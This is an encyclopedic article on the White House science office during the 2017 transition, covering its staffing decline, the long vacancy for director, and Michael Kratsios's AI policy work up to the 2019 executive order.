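# The 2017 White House transition and Michael Kratsios as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer

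## The White House science and technology offices before January 2017

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the part of the White House that advises the president on science and technology. Under President Obama, its technology staff also led the administration's work on artificial intelligence. Almost all of that staff had left by the spring of 2017, and OSTP then had no confirmed director until January 2019. Michael Kratsios, formerly chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, ran technology policy in those years as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer. Critics and defenders still disagree about what he and the administration did with the office. Much of the argument depends on how OSTP works, in particular which of its parts are required by law, which exist at the president's discretion, and who employs the people who work there.

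### OSTP and the law behind it

Richard Nixon abolished the White House Office of Science and Technology in 1973 and split its work between the National Science Foundation and the National Security Council. Earlier presidents had also set up and disbanded their scientific boards. Gerald Ford chose to rebuild by statute instead of executive order, and on 11 May 1976 he signed the act creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017) gives the fullest account of the resulting structure.

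The president nominates the OSTP director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Under the act, the director advises the president on the scientific side of national problems, judges the scale and quality of federal research, helps with the research budget, and helps the president lead and coordinate federal research and development. These duties don't give the director command over anyone, which is clearest in the budget process. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, first set overall research priorities. The agencies then draft proposals and negotiate them with OMB, and the president and the OMB director make the final decisions. OSTP can advise throughout, but it can't overrule an agency or OMB.

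A director's influence depends heavily on access to the president. Some presidents have given their director a second title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which needs no Senate vote and tends to bring more access. Obama's director, John Holdren, held both titles, while George W. Bush's, John Marburger, was only director.

The president may appoint up to four associate directors below the director, again with Senate confirmation, and may divide the subjects among them as he likes. Bill Clinton and Obama each filled four of these posts, Bush filled two and Donald Trump one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). But three of the four posts were vacant on the roster of Obama's outgoing staff that the technology site Motherboard published in 2017.

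OSTP coordinates the agencies through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Clinton established by executive order in November 1993. The president formally chairs the council and department heads are its members, but it rarely meets at that level. OSTP staff and lower-ranking agency officials do the work in committees and subcommittees. The NSTC has no appropriation of its own, and most of the money for coordination came from the agencies. They contributed $18.1 million in fiscal year 2015 to coordinate their joint programs, while OSTP's own budget never exceeded $7.0 million in the Obama years.

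Martha Joynt Kumar, director of the White House Transition Project, told Nextgov (2017) that the structure of the White House isn't set in law, and that a president can drop offices and create new ones. This is true of most of the White House, and of OSTP's internal divisions and staff size. It is less true of OSTP itself, because Congress established the office and the position of director by a law that a president can't repeal, though he can leave the position empty.

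### The US Chief Technology Officer

The post of US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) had a much weaker legal basis. Obama promised it as a candidate in November 2007, and his campaign described someone who would modernize the government's technology, with secure networks, open records and a wireless system connecting police and fire crews. When he named Aneesh Chopra, Virginia's secretary of technology, to the post on 18 April 2009, he described a broader role that included creating jobs and reducing health care costs through innovation. Sargent (2010), in *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration*, treats these as two distinct roles: a sort of chief information officer above those of the agencies, and an advocate for new technology across the economy.

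The Association of American Universities opposed the second role. It asked Obama to confine the CTO to the government's own use of technology and to keep a single science and technology adviser, the OSTP director. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in 2008 for a CTO who could advise the president on all areas of technology. He later worked in the CTO's office.

A year into Chopra's tenure as CTO, Sargent found no formal job description and called the official duties largely undefined. Chopra had three deputies and one assistant deputy. He served as CTO at the president's discretion and was also OSTP's associate director for technology, a post for which the Senate confirmed him on 21 May 2009. He reported to Holdren as associate director, but as CTO he was an assistant to the president, equal in rank to Holdren.

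His successors did not hold the associate directorship. Todd Park, a serial entrepreneur, took over in 2012 and Megan Smith, a Google executive, in 2014. Holdren told a House committee in March 2014 that the CTO did not report to him. The CTO's staff (the CTO office) was nonetheless part of OSTP and funded through it.

Because so little about the job was written down, the work depended on who held it. Chopra worked on open data, technical standards and health technology. Park helped to rescue HealthCare.gov, the government's insurance website, after its disastrous launch in 2013. Smith, a mechanical engineer by training, worked on open government and the diversity of the technology workforce. *Congress makes the role of U.S. chief technology officer permanent* (2017) is the source for these descriptions. Its publisher, the Sunlight Foundation, campaigned for open government and plainly admired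 all three.

The deputies needed no Senate confirmation and divided the work by specialty. Alexander Macgillivray, a former general counsel of Twitter, was named on the same day as Smith, according to Primack's *Obama makes it official* (2014). Axios' *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer* describes the pair's task as bringing a Silicon Valley mentality to Washington through technical hiring, computer science education and modernizing government. DJ Patil was deputy for data policy and also the government's chief data scientist. Felten arrived in May 2015, after serving as the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. His arrival brought the number of deputies to four, including Ryan Panchadsaram, according to Otto's *White House names Ed Felten deputy CTO*. A Deputy US CTO in the Obama years was thus one of several specialists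 working under a CTO with direct access to the president. Kratsios had a rather different job under the same title because there was no CTO above him.

Sargent had warned in 2010 that an office resting only on presidential authority would last only as long as presidents wanted it. Congress's response became law only on 6 January 2017, when Obama signed the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act two weeks before he left office. The Sunlight Foundation welcomed the act as making the CTO permanent, but the text on govinfo says the president "is authorized to designate 1 of the Associate Directors" as US CTO. That clause permits the designation but does not require it. A CTO appointed this way would rank below the OSTP director and need Senate confirmation. The Sunlight Foundation disliked the extra layer and urged Trump to make his CTO an assistant to the president as well. A deputy CTO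 could start work without either the designation or a Senate vote.

### Who works at OSTP

OSTP has a small payroll, but in most administrations many more people have worked there. It paid for 23 to 33 full-time positions a year from fiscal year 1996 to 2013, while OMB had about 470 in 2014. By Motherboard's count, 117 people worked at OSTP on 1 March 2016.

Staff on loan account for most of the difference. OSTP generally pays its political appointees, whom each administration picks, and its career civil servants, who stay from one president to the next. Other federal agencies lend it "detailees", who keep their old job, grade and salary while they work at the White House. Universities, state governments and research centers lend people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program, and either side may pay them. Fellows are scientists and engineers, most of them with recent doctorates,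 who generally come for a year with funding from an outside organization. Obama's OSTP began with about 30 people on loan or on fellowships and ended with about 70, which the Congressional Research Service puts at roughly two-thirds of the late-Obama staff. The share was about the same under Clinton and about half under George W. Bush.

A staff like this shrinks at the end of a presidency, whoever wins the election. Political appointees leave with the president who chose them, fellowships end, and detailees return to their home agencies. Many people know their leaving date well in advance. When Felten was appointed, Princeton CITP, the university center he directed, announced that he would be at the White House full-time from 1 June 2015 until 31 December 2016. That end date was three weeks before the inauguration, and the center set it long before either party had a nominee.

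Only career staff stay by default when the president changes, and OSTP had 14 of them in July 2017. Some science policy experts had argued for years that it needed more, so that knowledge of how things work would survive the change. Because every new administration has to recruit most of its OSTP staff, a sharp drop in numbers in January 2017 is weak evidence of anything by itself, and the pace of rehiring is more informative.

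### The CTO office at the end of 2016

The CTO office had 24 people before the November 2016 election, according to *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* (Kang and Shear, 2017). Motherboard's roster has 21 names, perhaps because it dates from a slightly different time. Smith is at the top, followed by four deputies (Felten, Macgillivray, Patil and Corinna Zarek), ten senior policy advisors, four policy advisors and two special assistants.

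Most of these people did not work on AI. The White House web page *Office of the Chief Technology Officer* lists "The Future of Artificial Intelligence" as one of eight public policy topics, alongside patents, radio spectrum and precision medicine. Two other headings cover the technical capacity of the government and of the country, with projects on police data, disaster response and broadband access.

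Two members of the office held positions on the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Terah Lyons, a policy advisor to Smith, was its executive secretary. Lyons led a portfolio that also included robotics and intelligent transportation, according to *Terah Lyons*, a biographical page from the Washington think tank CNAS.

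In May 2016 the White House announced the subcommittee and four public workshops, listed in Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*. The workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July and covered law and governance in Seattle, AI for social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and near-term social and economic effects in New York. The White House (2016) reported that by September OSTP had held five events and received 161 responses to a public call for comments.

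Twenty departments and agencies had seats on the subcommittee, from the Defense Department and the CIA to the Social Security Administration, as did seven offices of the White House and its executive staff. Members were to follow the state of the art, watch for milestones in AI, share good practice across the government and advise on research priorities. The subcommittee also wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first of three White House documents on AI that year (the Obama AI reports). The others were the National AI R&D Strategic Plan (the R&D plan) and a study of automation and the economy.

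At the handover, AI policy inside the CTO office formally depended on two people, and both had left by the spring. The subcommittee was less vulnerable to the change of president because Garris worked for an agency and the charter ran six months into the next presidency. His slides for the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, give its term as 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017.

### Chronology, January 2017 to August 2019

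- **5 January 2017:** Holdren and Smith (2017), in *Exit Memo*, put AI among 20 "frontiers" for future work and point to the 2016 reports.
- **6 January 2017:** Obama signs the act that gives the US CTO a basis in law.
- **20 January 2017:** Trump takes office.
- **27 March 2017:** An OSTP staff list has Ted Wackler as acting director and Kratsios as Deputy US CTO.
- **31 March 2017:** The CTO's staff is down to one person.
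- **30 June 2017:** OSTP's science division is empty after its last three employees leave, according to CBS News' *Science division of White House office left empty as last staffers depart*.
- **17 July 2017:** OSTP has 36 staff, of whom 15 are detailees.
- **31 July 2017:** The first charter of the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI reaches its end date. The administration keeps the group.
- **10 May 2018:** Kratsios announces the Select Committee on AI, an NSTC committee of senior agency officials.
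- **26 October 2018:** The government's computing research program dates its collection of public comments on revising the R&D plan, NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). Its disclaimer lists both the new Select Committee and the older subcommittee.
- **January 2019:** The Senate confirms Kelvin Droegemeier as OSTP director.
- **11 February 2019:** Trump signs an executive order launching the American AI Initiative.
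- **April 2019:** Trump nominates Kratsios as associate director for technology and names him US CTO. OSTP has 58 staff at the end of the month, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019).
- **June 2019:** The administration publishes an updated R&D plan.
- **1 August 2019:** The Senate confirms Kratsios.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether the Trump administration neglected OSTP or deliberately kept it small, whether Kratsios had an AI policy before 2019, and whether the Trump White House dropped the Obama AI reports or continued them.

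## Was the office neglected or deliberately kept small?

Ten weeks after the inauguration, Kang and Shear reported that it was unclear whether the vacancies at OSTP came from slow hiring or from a president who cared less about science than Obama had. Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president and one of the designers of the internet, told them that science looked like "a low priority at the White House". Kumar Garg, an OSTP adviser who left after the election, said the administration was "flying blind". An anonymous White House official attributed the vacancies to timing and promised new staff soon.

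Later evidence suggests that the staff was deliberately kept small. Officials wanted a smaller office than Obama's, and by the spring of 2019 it was about the size they had described. But wanting a smaller staff doesn't explain why Trump took more than eighteen months to nominate a director.

### The handover

Holdren says his team had one contact with Trump's people about the transition, a week before the inauguration. Reed Cordish, a real-estate developer who became an assistant to the president for technology initiatives, came alone and stayed an hour. Holdren's staff gave him a transition book of more than 100 chapters and "never heard a peep back". Another person in the room told CBS News that Cordish wanted to "make sure you guys stick around", but by then most of the staff had made other plans. CBS News' *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town*, from November 2017, gives the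 fullest account of the meeting, which Holdren had also described that spring in Physics World's *Science not a priority in Trump White House, says physicist John Holdren*.

Holdren also told Physics World that Kratsios, whom he described as a member of Trump's landing team, had been working very hard to understand the science adviser's role. So someone on Trump's side was studying the office, though apparently without asking many of the people who worked there. One senior staff member told CBS that he left early because he never got the chance to tell Kratsios about his work. A woman who had stayed on in the science division described her last months there to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, which had campaigned for a science adviser. She had been told to keep everything going until a director arrived. She had hoped to help the next team settle in, but "there just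 wasn't a next team, or hasn't been yet".

### How many people were left

Published staff counts for OSTP disagree because they cover different people. The roster of 27 March 2017, which Motherboard obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, is the most useful because it lists names. Of roughly 114 positions under Obama, more than 70 were empty, and about 40 people remained. Eight of them were administrative staff, including a budget analyst and an IT specialist. Others headed multi-agency research programs, such as the one for nanotechnology, and a narrower count could leave them out.

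Budget documents count only the full-time positions that OSTP pays for, 33 in fiscal year 2017, and omit detailees and fellows. Comparing that figure with a headcount from the Obama years makes the collapse in staffing look larger than it was.

Three other sources help fill in the dates. Kassel (2017) reposted part of an article by Jeffrey Mervis of *Science* that included Holdren's own figures. Marshall (2017), in *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office*, used a second roster, dated 31 July 2017. Kramer (2019), in *A new member of the science adviser fraternity*, gave a round number for the month of Droegemeier's confirmation.

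| Date | Number | Source | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2016 | 117 | Motherboard | OSTP employees, including 19 fellows |
| Peak under Obama | 135 | Holdren, in Kassel | All of OSTP, two-thirds of them on loan |
| End of Obama's term | about 114 | Motherboard | Positions on the Obama staff list |
| Before the November 2016 election | 24 | Kang and Shear | CTO office only |
| 20 January 2017 | 30 | Kassel | OSTP after detailees had gone home |
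| 27 March 2017 | about 40 | Motherboard | Named people, including administrative staff |
| 31 March 2017 | 1 | Kang and Shear | CTO office only |
| 30 June 2017 | 35 | Official, in CBS News | All of OSTP |
| 17 July 2017 | 36 | Congressional Research Service | 3 political, 14 career, 15 detailees, 4 others |
| 31 July 2017 | 38 | Marshall | People on the OSTP roster |
| November 2017 | 45 | CBS News | "Staffers", not defined |
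| January 2019 | about 40 | Kramer | People working at OSTP |
| 30 April 2019 | 58 | Congressional Research Service | 3 political, 20 career, 23 detailees, 12 others |

Holdren's figure of 30 for inauguration day seems inconsistent with the 40 names on the March list, since the administration had hired almost nobody in between. He may have been counting only policy staff. Without the eight administrators and the two new arrivals, Kratsios and an assistant, the March list comes to about 30. Either way, by Holdren's numbers, most of the decline happened before Trump took office. The office then stayed at 35 to 45 people for two years, which needs explaining, since Holdren told Marshall that new administrations have typically rebuilt the staff by August.

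The departures also matched staff members' terms of employment more closely than the subjects they worked on. Marshall found that 15 of 20 positions in the energy and environment division were empty, including every assistant directorship for climate, and Holdren called this a symptom of the wider retreat on climate policy. But the CTO office lost an even larger share. All 21 of its Obama-era members on Motherboard's roster had left by 30 March, while the budget and administration staff hadn't changed. The empty climate posts are therefore weak evidence that anyone singled them out, though leaving them empty afterwards was a choice.

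### The science division

On 30 June 2017 the last three employees of OSTP's science division left, and CBS News reported that the division, which had nine people under Obama, was empty. One of the three, Eleanor Celeste, tweeted "Science division out. Mic drop." The next day Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the deputy press secretary, told HuffPost, "This is not true." An unnamed official added that 12 people were working in the science division and that the three contracts had expired. Grant reported a similar account in *White House Science Office in Flux*: the terms were prearranged, other staff had taken over the work, and OSTP still had plenty of people with doctorates.

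The two sides were probably counting different things. Marshall's roster from a month later confirms that all nine members of the old division had left. But officials were already sorting the remaining staff under three informal headings (science, technology and national security), and one complained to Eos that the reports were "splitting hairs" about Holdren's structure. An official also told MIT Technology Review, for *The gaping dangerous hole in the Trump administration*, that 13 staff members with doctorates worked mainly on science and national security. So OSTP still had scientists, but Sanders's flat denial was misleading about the division CBS had described.

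### The case for a smaller office, or none

The argument for closing OSTP predates Trump's election. In June 2016 Spencer, Carafano and colleagues (2016), in *Science Policy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged the next president to eliminate it. They argued mainly that the office was redundant, because agency heads already give the president scientific advice and presidents since the 1930s have set up their own boards when they wanted more. They also called OSTP's mission vague and objected that Congress had less control over the office because other budgets paid for more than half its staff. They thought it got little done, citing its proposal to cut or merge half of the government's science education programs, which failed because people feared for the programs they favored.

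Holdren replied in MIT Technology Review that a president without OSTP has to rely on department heads who may each have their own agenda. His argument is persuasive where agencies compete for the same research money, but less so for routine advice, which an agency can supply well.

Spencer and colleagues suggested "electing not to staff" the office if Congress wouldn't act, and that looks a lot like what happened. Ambrose (2016) reported in *Advocate for Eliminating OSTP Appointed to Trump Transition Team* that James Carafano also joined Trump's transition. But the transition sent teams to agencies across the government, so his place on one doesn't show that he had any say over OSTP.

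The administration's budget request suggests that it did not intend to abolish OSTP. For fiscal year 2018 it asked for $5.544 million and 33 positions, almost exactly what the office already had, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration also made little use of outside committees, the Heritage alternative. The main such committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was still "moribund" in January 2019, according to Kramer.

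Trump gave some support to the idea that the vacancies were deliberate. In February 2017 he told Fox News that he didn't want to fill many government jobs "because they're unnecessary to have". He was answering a question about vacancies across the government, not at OSTP specifically, so the remark shows only a general willingness to leave posts empty.

Officials only gradually began to explain the smaller office as planned. In March, one spoke only of timing. On 30 June, another told CBS News that OSTP had usually had 50 to 60 policy experts before Obama, and in late July an official told Eos of "a slow build" that probably wouldn't reach Obama's numbers. In August, Marshall's article and Scientific American's *Obama's Science Experts Operate Unofficial Shadow Network* both gave a target of about 60, which the latter equated with the office's size under George W. Bush.

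The comparison with Bush is roughly fair. Kang and Shear put Bush's OSTP at 50 people, and Holdren told MIT Technology Review that he inherited 45. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 30 to 40 detailees a year, about half the staff, implies a total of 60 to 80. Holdren conceded to Marshall that 50 or 60 people could perform the basic functions if the top posts were filled, but said they could not take on new initiatives.

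That proviso is a problem for the defense, because an office of 60 needs a director as much as an office of 135 does, and this one reached 58 staff only after it got a director.

### 712 days without a director

Ted Wackler, a career civil servant who had stayed on from earlier administrations, was acting director and led the NSTC. Eos called Kratsios the "public face" of the office, and Scientific American reported that his public calendar showed some meetings about choosing a science adviser. He appeared in four of the first five posts on OSTP's new Twitter account. Despite his prominence, Kratsios had none of the director's legal powers, and Wackler's powers were also limited.

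Thomas (2018), in *Many Science Leadership Positions Remain Vacant After Trump's First Year*, explains that acting officials have little room to start initiatives or speak for an administration on policy. Under the Vacancies Act of 1998, they also lost their "acting" status on 16 November 2017 if the president had named no nominee. After that, only the agency's head could make decisions that the law assigned to the vacant post, and at OSTP the vacant post was that of the agency's head.

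On the same day, seven Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to fill the senior positions. They noted that he hadn't answered their first letter, sent in April (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Senator Hassan Leads Group of Colleagues in Letter to Trump*, 2017). The senators sat on the committee that would vet the nominees and promised to review them carefully, but Trump hadn't sent them any.

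Trump had started looking for a director by January 2017, when he met the physicist William Happer and the computer scientist David Gelernter. Gelernter said in April that the White House had "never considered" leaving the job empty, according to The New Republic's *Can the White House Office of Science Survive Trump?*. In late July an official told Eos that the choice was overdue and could be settled within four to six weeks. Happer and Gelernter had heard nothing recently by then, and the nomination came a year later. Such a long delay after an early start looks more like neglect than a plan to do without a director.

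Trump nominated Kelvin Droegemeier as OSTP director on 1 August 2018, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 2 January 2019. The post had been empty for 712 days, the longest vacancy since Congress created OSTP, according to *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire* (Behrens, 2019). That is just under two years, though some accounts say more than two. Trump took 558 days to nominate him, and the Senate took another 154 to confirm him, even though its committee approved him quickly and nobody in Congress openly opposed him.

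Earlier presidents got their first director confirmed much faster. By the dates in AIP's *Trump Lags Predecessors in Naming Science Agency Leaders*, the Senate confirmed Bill Clinton's eight days after the inauguration and Obama's after 58. Ronald Reagan's took 185 days, George H. W. Bush's 195 and George W. Bush's 276. Trump's defenders could fairly cite George W. Bush as a precedent until October 2017, when Trump had gone more than 276 days without a confirmed director.

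Droegemeier was a meteorologist and former vice president for research at the University of Oklahoma who had served under both Bush and Obama on the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. Chemistry World's *Trump finally names a science adviser after record delay* reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a frequent critic of the administration, applauded the choice. At his hearing he named three priorities: coordinating federal research, building a diverse technical workforce, and finding new kinds of public-private partnership to bring research to market. He also promised to give the president unbiased results. But he didn't get the second title, assistant to the president, that had given Holdren easier access.

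### What the vacancies changed

Many of the people who described the damage were former Obama staff, and they weren't independent of one another. Scientific American reported that dozens of them, including Holdren, kept in touch through email lists and conference calls, advised Democrats in Congress and continued to promote the Obama science agenda. The officials who answered them were mostly anonymous. Reported effects backed by checkable evidence therefore deserve more weight than either side's general verdict.

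Some of OSTP's work stopped. Kang and Shear reported that its staff no longer regularly joined the president's daily briefings, and that the remaining advisers had stopped circulating daily memos on subjects including the regulation of machine learning. The White House science fair, which officials had promised in April 2017, didn't take place that year.

The effect on the budget is only partly documented. Kei Koizumi had worked on research spending as OSTP's assistant director for federal research and development. His post was empty when the administration wrote its 2018 budget, which CBS News says cut research and development by 20 percent. "There's no new me," Koizumi said that August. A successor might not have softened the cuts, because OSTP can only advise and the president and OMB decide. Still, Happer, who saw no hostility to science in Trump, told Eos that "sensible help from OSTP"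 would have produced a better budget.

Even a prompt nomination might have come too late to shape that budget. Trump published the first version in March 2017, and the Senate had not confirmed Holdren until March 2009, eight years earlier.

Claims about crises and foreign policy go further than the evidence. The senators correctly wrote that OSTP lacked key leaders when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck, but they named no decision that went wrong as a result. They argued similarly about Iran and North Korea. Holdren was more careful about Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. He told Eos that science had not been represented in the discussions, but he wouldn't claim that it would have changed the decision.

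## Did Kratsios have an AI policy between 2017 and 2019?

While OSTP had no director, Kratsios was mainly responsible for the White House's work on AI. He said that AI had been a priority from the first day, but his critics said that they could see no strategy. The timeline supports the critics, because the administration had no government-wide AI plan with tasks and deadlines until February 2019, though it also supports the narrower claim that Kratsios was already working on AI in 2017.

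### From Thiel Capital to the White House

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and a thesis on the economy and voting in Greece. After two short jobs as a financial analyst, he joined Clarium Capital, a hedge fund founded by Peter Thiel. The employment history he gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 lists him as Clarium's chief compliance officer, then its chief financial officer, and from 2014 as chief of staff at Thiel Capital. Thiel, Trump's most prominent supporter in Silicon Valley, helped Kratsios get a place on the transition team, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Michael Kratsios ’08*.

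ProPublica's *Michael John Kotsakas Kratsios* lists his White House start date as 21 February 2017 and his salary as $165,300. Thiel Capital still owed him a bonus that depended on the firm's results through the end of 2017, so he had a disclosed financial interest in his former employer during his first ten months in office.

Kratsios was both Deputy US CTO, a post inside OSTP, and Deputy Assistant to the President, a White House staff rank one step below the one Holdren had held. Neither title required a Senate hearing. According to his own list of testimony, he first appeared before Congress on 17 July 2019, almost two and a half years after he started.

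The second title gave him enough standing to sign instructions to agencies alongside the director of OMB, but apparently not access to Trump. Holdren told Government Executive's *Science in the Age of Trump* (2018) that Kratsios needed help from someone with that access to send the president a memo or get an appointment. Holdren was relying on what he had heard from others, and he was not hostile to Kratsios, whom he called "intelligent and energetic and well-meaning".

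Kratsios shared control even inside OSTP. In February 2018, Scientific American's *Trump’s Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree* reported that a White House official had described a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Ted Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard.

### Other offices with a claim on technology

Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, ran the new White House Office of American Innovation. Vice described its mission as similar to that of OSTP's technology and innovation division. In June 2017 Kushner's office launched the American Technology Council and brought in 18 chief executives and three university presidents to discuss modernizing government services, according to the White House's *The American Technology Council Summit to Modernize Government Services*. Reed Cordish, the developer who had met Holdren's team before the inauguration, worked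 in Kushner's office as an assistant to the president, so he outranked Kratsios. The Benton Institute's *President Trump tech adviser Reed Cordish is leaving the White House* reported that Brooke Rollins of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, replaced him.

This arrangement roughly separated the two jobs that Obama had combined in the US CTO role. Kushner's office led work on the government's own computer systems, while Kratsios dealt with new technology in the wider economy. The National Security Council was another competitor, and a later OSTP official told Statecraft that OSTP tends to be the council's "little brother" on technology.

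### The critics' case

Many critics first objected to his lack of technical training. Neal Lane, who had been Bill Clinton's science adviser, called Kratsios "a technologically inexperienced Silicon Valley financier" in the New York Times in January 2018. In 2025 Lane said that he couldn't have taken account of what Kratsios went on to do. But the job had never required a technical degree. Alexander Macgillivray, one of Obama's deputy CTOs, was a lawyer. Unlike Kratsios, however, Macgillivray worked under a CTO and alongside a computer scientist, Ed Felten.

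The more serious complaint is that the White House had no national AI strategy. In July 2017 China published a plan, similar to the Obama AI reports, to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Seven months later, Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, said that people in the field were "still waiting on the White House to provide some direction". Jack Clark, then head of policy at OpenAI, said that small government programs might be doing good work, but "we don't have a central national strategy". Thomas Kalil, who had run OSTP's technology and innovation division under Obama, objected to proposed cuts in research. All three spoke to Metz (2018) for *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*.

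Kalil had an obvious stake in the comparison with Obama, but Hwang and Clark had less of one. Anonymous complaints about how Kratsios managed the office, like the one CBS News reported, are weaker evidence.

### Kratsios's answer

Kratsios told Metz that AI had been a priority "since Day 1", particularly for national security and economic growth. He said that many of his staff were looking at AI issues and that he met with the coordinating committee Obama's staff had set up. He described a limited role for his office, saying that "the front line of A.I. policy is at the agencies" while the White House convenes and coordinates.

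This describes OSTP's powers accurately but doesn't explain the lack of a strategy. Coordinating bodies can write plans, and the NSTC wrote one for AI research in 2016, when it had no more authority than in 2018.

He gave a fuller argument in his speech at the White House AI summit on 10 May 2018. He said AI was still in its infancy and most of its benefits and dangers were unknown, so the government had no excuse for intervening early. He also said barriers would only drive the work overseas. He cited Edison's light bulb, Bell's telephone and the Wright brothers' first flight as advances the government had not held back with rules, and complained that American rules would stop the drones delivering medicines in Rwanda from flying in Raleigh.

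The historical examples support waiting to regulate, but they are little help in deciding how long to wait, since governments did eventually regulate electricity, telephones and aircraft. They also don't address the February criticism from Clark, Hwang and Kalil, who had asked for direction and research money. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, who attended the summit, called for a national AI strategy built on research funding and access to government data, according to South China Morning Post's *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won’t get heavy hand*. A government can provide all of this without regulating anything, so one could want it and still agree with everything Kratsios said about regulation.

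### What he did in 2017

AI was not prominent in the administration's first months. Kratsios organized a White House event on emerging technology on 22 June 2017, with working sessions on drones, on wireless and connected devices, and on financing technology companies. Axios' preview, *Trump will discuss drones, wireless tech with investors, execs*, described OSTP as "far less active" than under Obama. According to the White House's account of the week, the company demonstrations for Trump that day included drones and 5G networks.

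In 2025, Kratsios gave the Senate a list of his publications and speeches. None of the six speeches from 2017 has AI in its title. His newspaper article that October was about drones, and his first listed article on AI was "Why the US Needs a Strategy for AI", published in Wired in February 2019.

A title may not show that an event involved AI, however. The entry for 27 September 2017 is a speech to G7 technology ministers in Italy, where Kratsios headed the US delegation. That meeting produced a document on AI, and in March 2018 OSTP negotiated another G7 statement on AI, according to a White House fact sheet. The statement recognized AI's value for economic growth and supported efforts to promote trust in it. So Kratsios's office was doing diplomatic work on AI well before the summit, although neither document assigned any tasks to American agencies.

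Kratsios's best evidence of an AI policy in 2017 is a budget memo. On 17 August, he and Mick Mulvaney, the director of OMB, issued *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017), the White House's customary instructions to agencies on which research to favor in their next budget drafts. The top priorities were military superiority, security, prosperity, energy dominance and health. AI wasn't one of the five, but the memo did direct agencies toward machine learning and autonomous systems. Kratsios later said that no earlier memo had prioritized them.

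That emphasis brought no extra money. Eos reported that the memo encouraged "budget neutral" investments, so an agency wanting to spend more on machine learning would have to spend less on something else. The memo also confirmed that the administration would cut back support for later-stage research and commercialization (Thomas, 2017, *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*). It covered all federal research in four pages, so it was hardly a response to China's plan.

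In February 2018 Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2019 named AI as a research priority, which the White House called another first. Other items on the administration's list of AI achievements had less to do with Kratsios or with AI. They included an order on apprenticeships, $200 million in grants for science and computing education, and the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a device that detects diabetic eye disease. The approval is an example of agencies being the "front line", but the FDA reviews medical devices whether or not the White House has an AI policy.

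### The May 2018 summit and the Select Committee

More than 100 officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders attended the summit. They split into sessions on research, the workforce, regulation and uses of AI in particular industries. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) contains the themes of these discussions, Kratsios's speech and the charter of the committee he announced that day.

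The speech changed the administration's position on jobs. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had earlier said that AI taking people's jobs was "not even on my radar screen". Kratsios said that some displacement was inevitable and that the government couldn't "sit idle hoping eventually the market will sort it out". His remedies were mostly measures already under way, such as apprenticeships and retraining grants.

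The new Select Committee on AI had three chairs, from OSTP, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency. The other members were the heads of research at the Defense and Energy Departments, the Commerce Department's head of standards and technology, the director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, and representatives of the National Security Council and OMB. They outranked the members of Obama's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which continued under the new committee's direction.

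The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities across agencies, improve planning, consider partnerships with companies and universities, and find government data and computing power that outside researchers could use. It could only make recommendations. It had no power to move money between agencies or make rules for companies, and its charter would expire at the end of 2020. The Labor, Transportation and Health Departments had sent people to the summit but got no seats, though the chairs could add them later. The committee was therefore well placed to coordinate research, but not to deal with the job losses that Kratsios had just called inevitable.

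MIT Technology Review's *The White House says a new AI task force will protect workers* saw the summit as a sign that the administration was now serious about AI. But it called the committee a "relatively small gesture" compared with what other countries had announced, and noted that the administration was reluctant to offer an overall plan or new funding. It also saw a contradiction in the administration's immigration rules, which made it harder for foreign AI experts to work in the United States. These criticisms seem fair for May 2018. The committee was a way to produce a strategy, which did not appear for another nine months.

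### Executive Order 13859

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which Trump signed on 11 February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative and put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating it. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets, and agencies that give education grants had to consider it in their fellowship programs. The order also set deadlines, counted from the day of signing:

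- **90 days:** OMB was to ask the public which government data and models would help AI research. The Select Committee was to make recommendations on education and the workforce.
- **120 days:** OMB was to update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and software. The national security adviser was to give Trump a plan for protecting American AI technology from rival countries.
- **180 days:** OMB was to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI, after publishing a draft for comment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to produce a plan for technical standards, and the Select Committee was to report on cloud computing for researchers.

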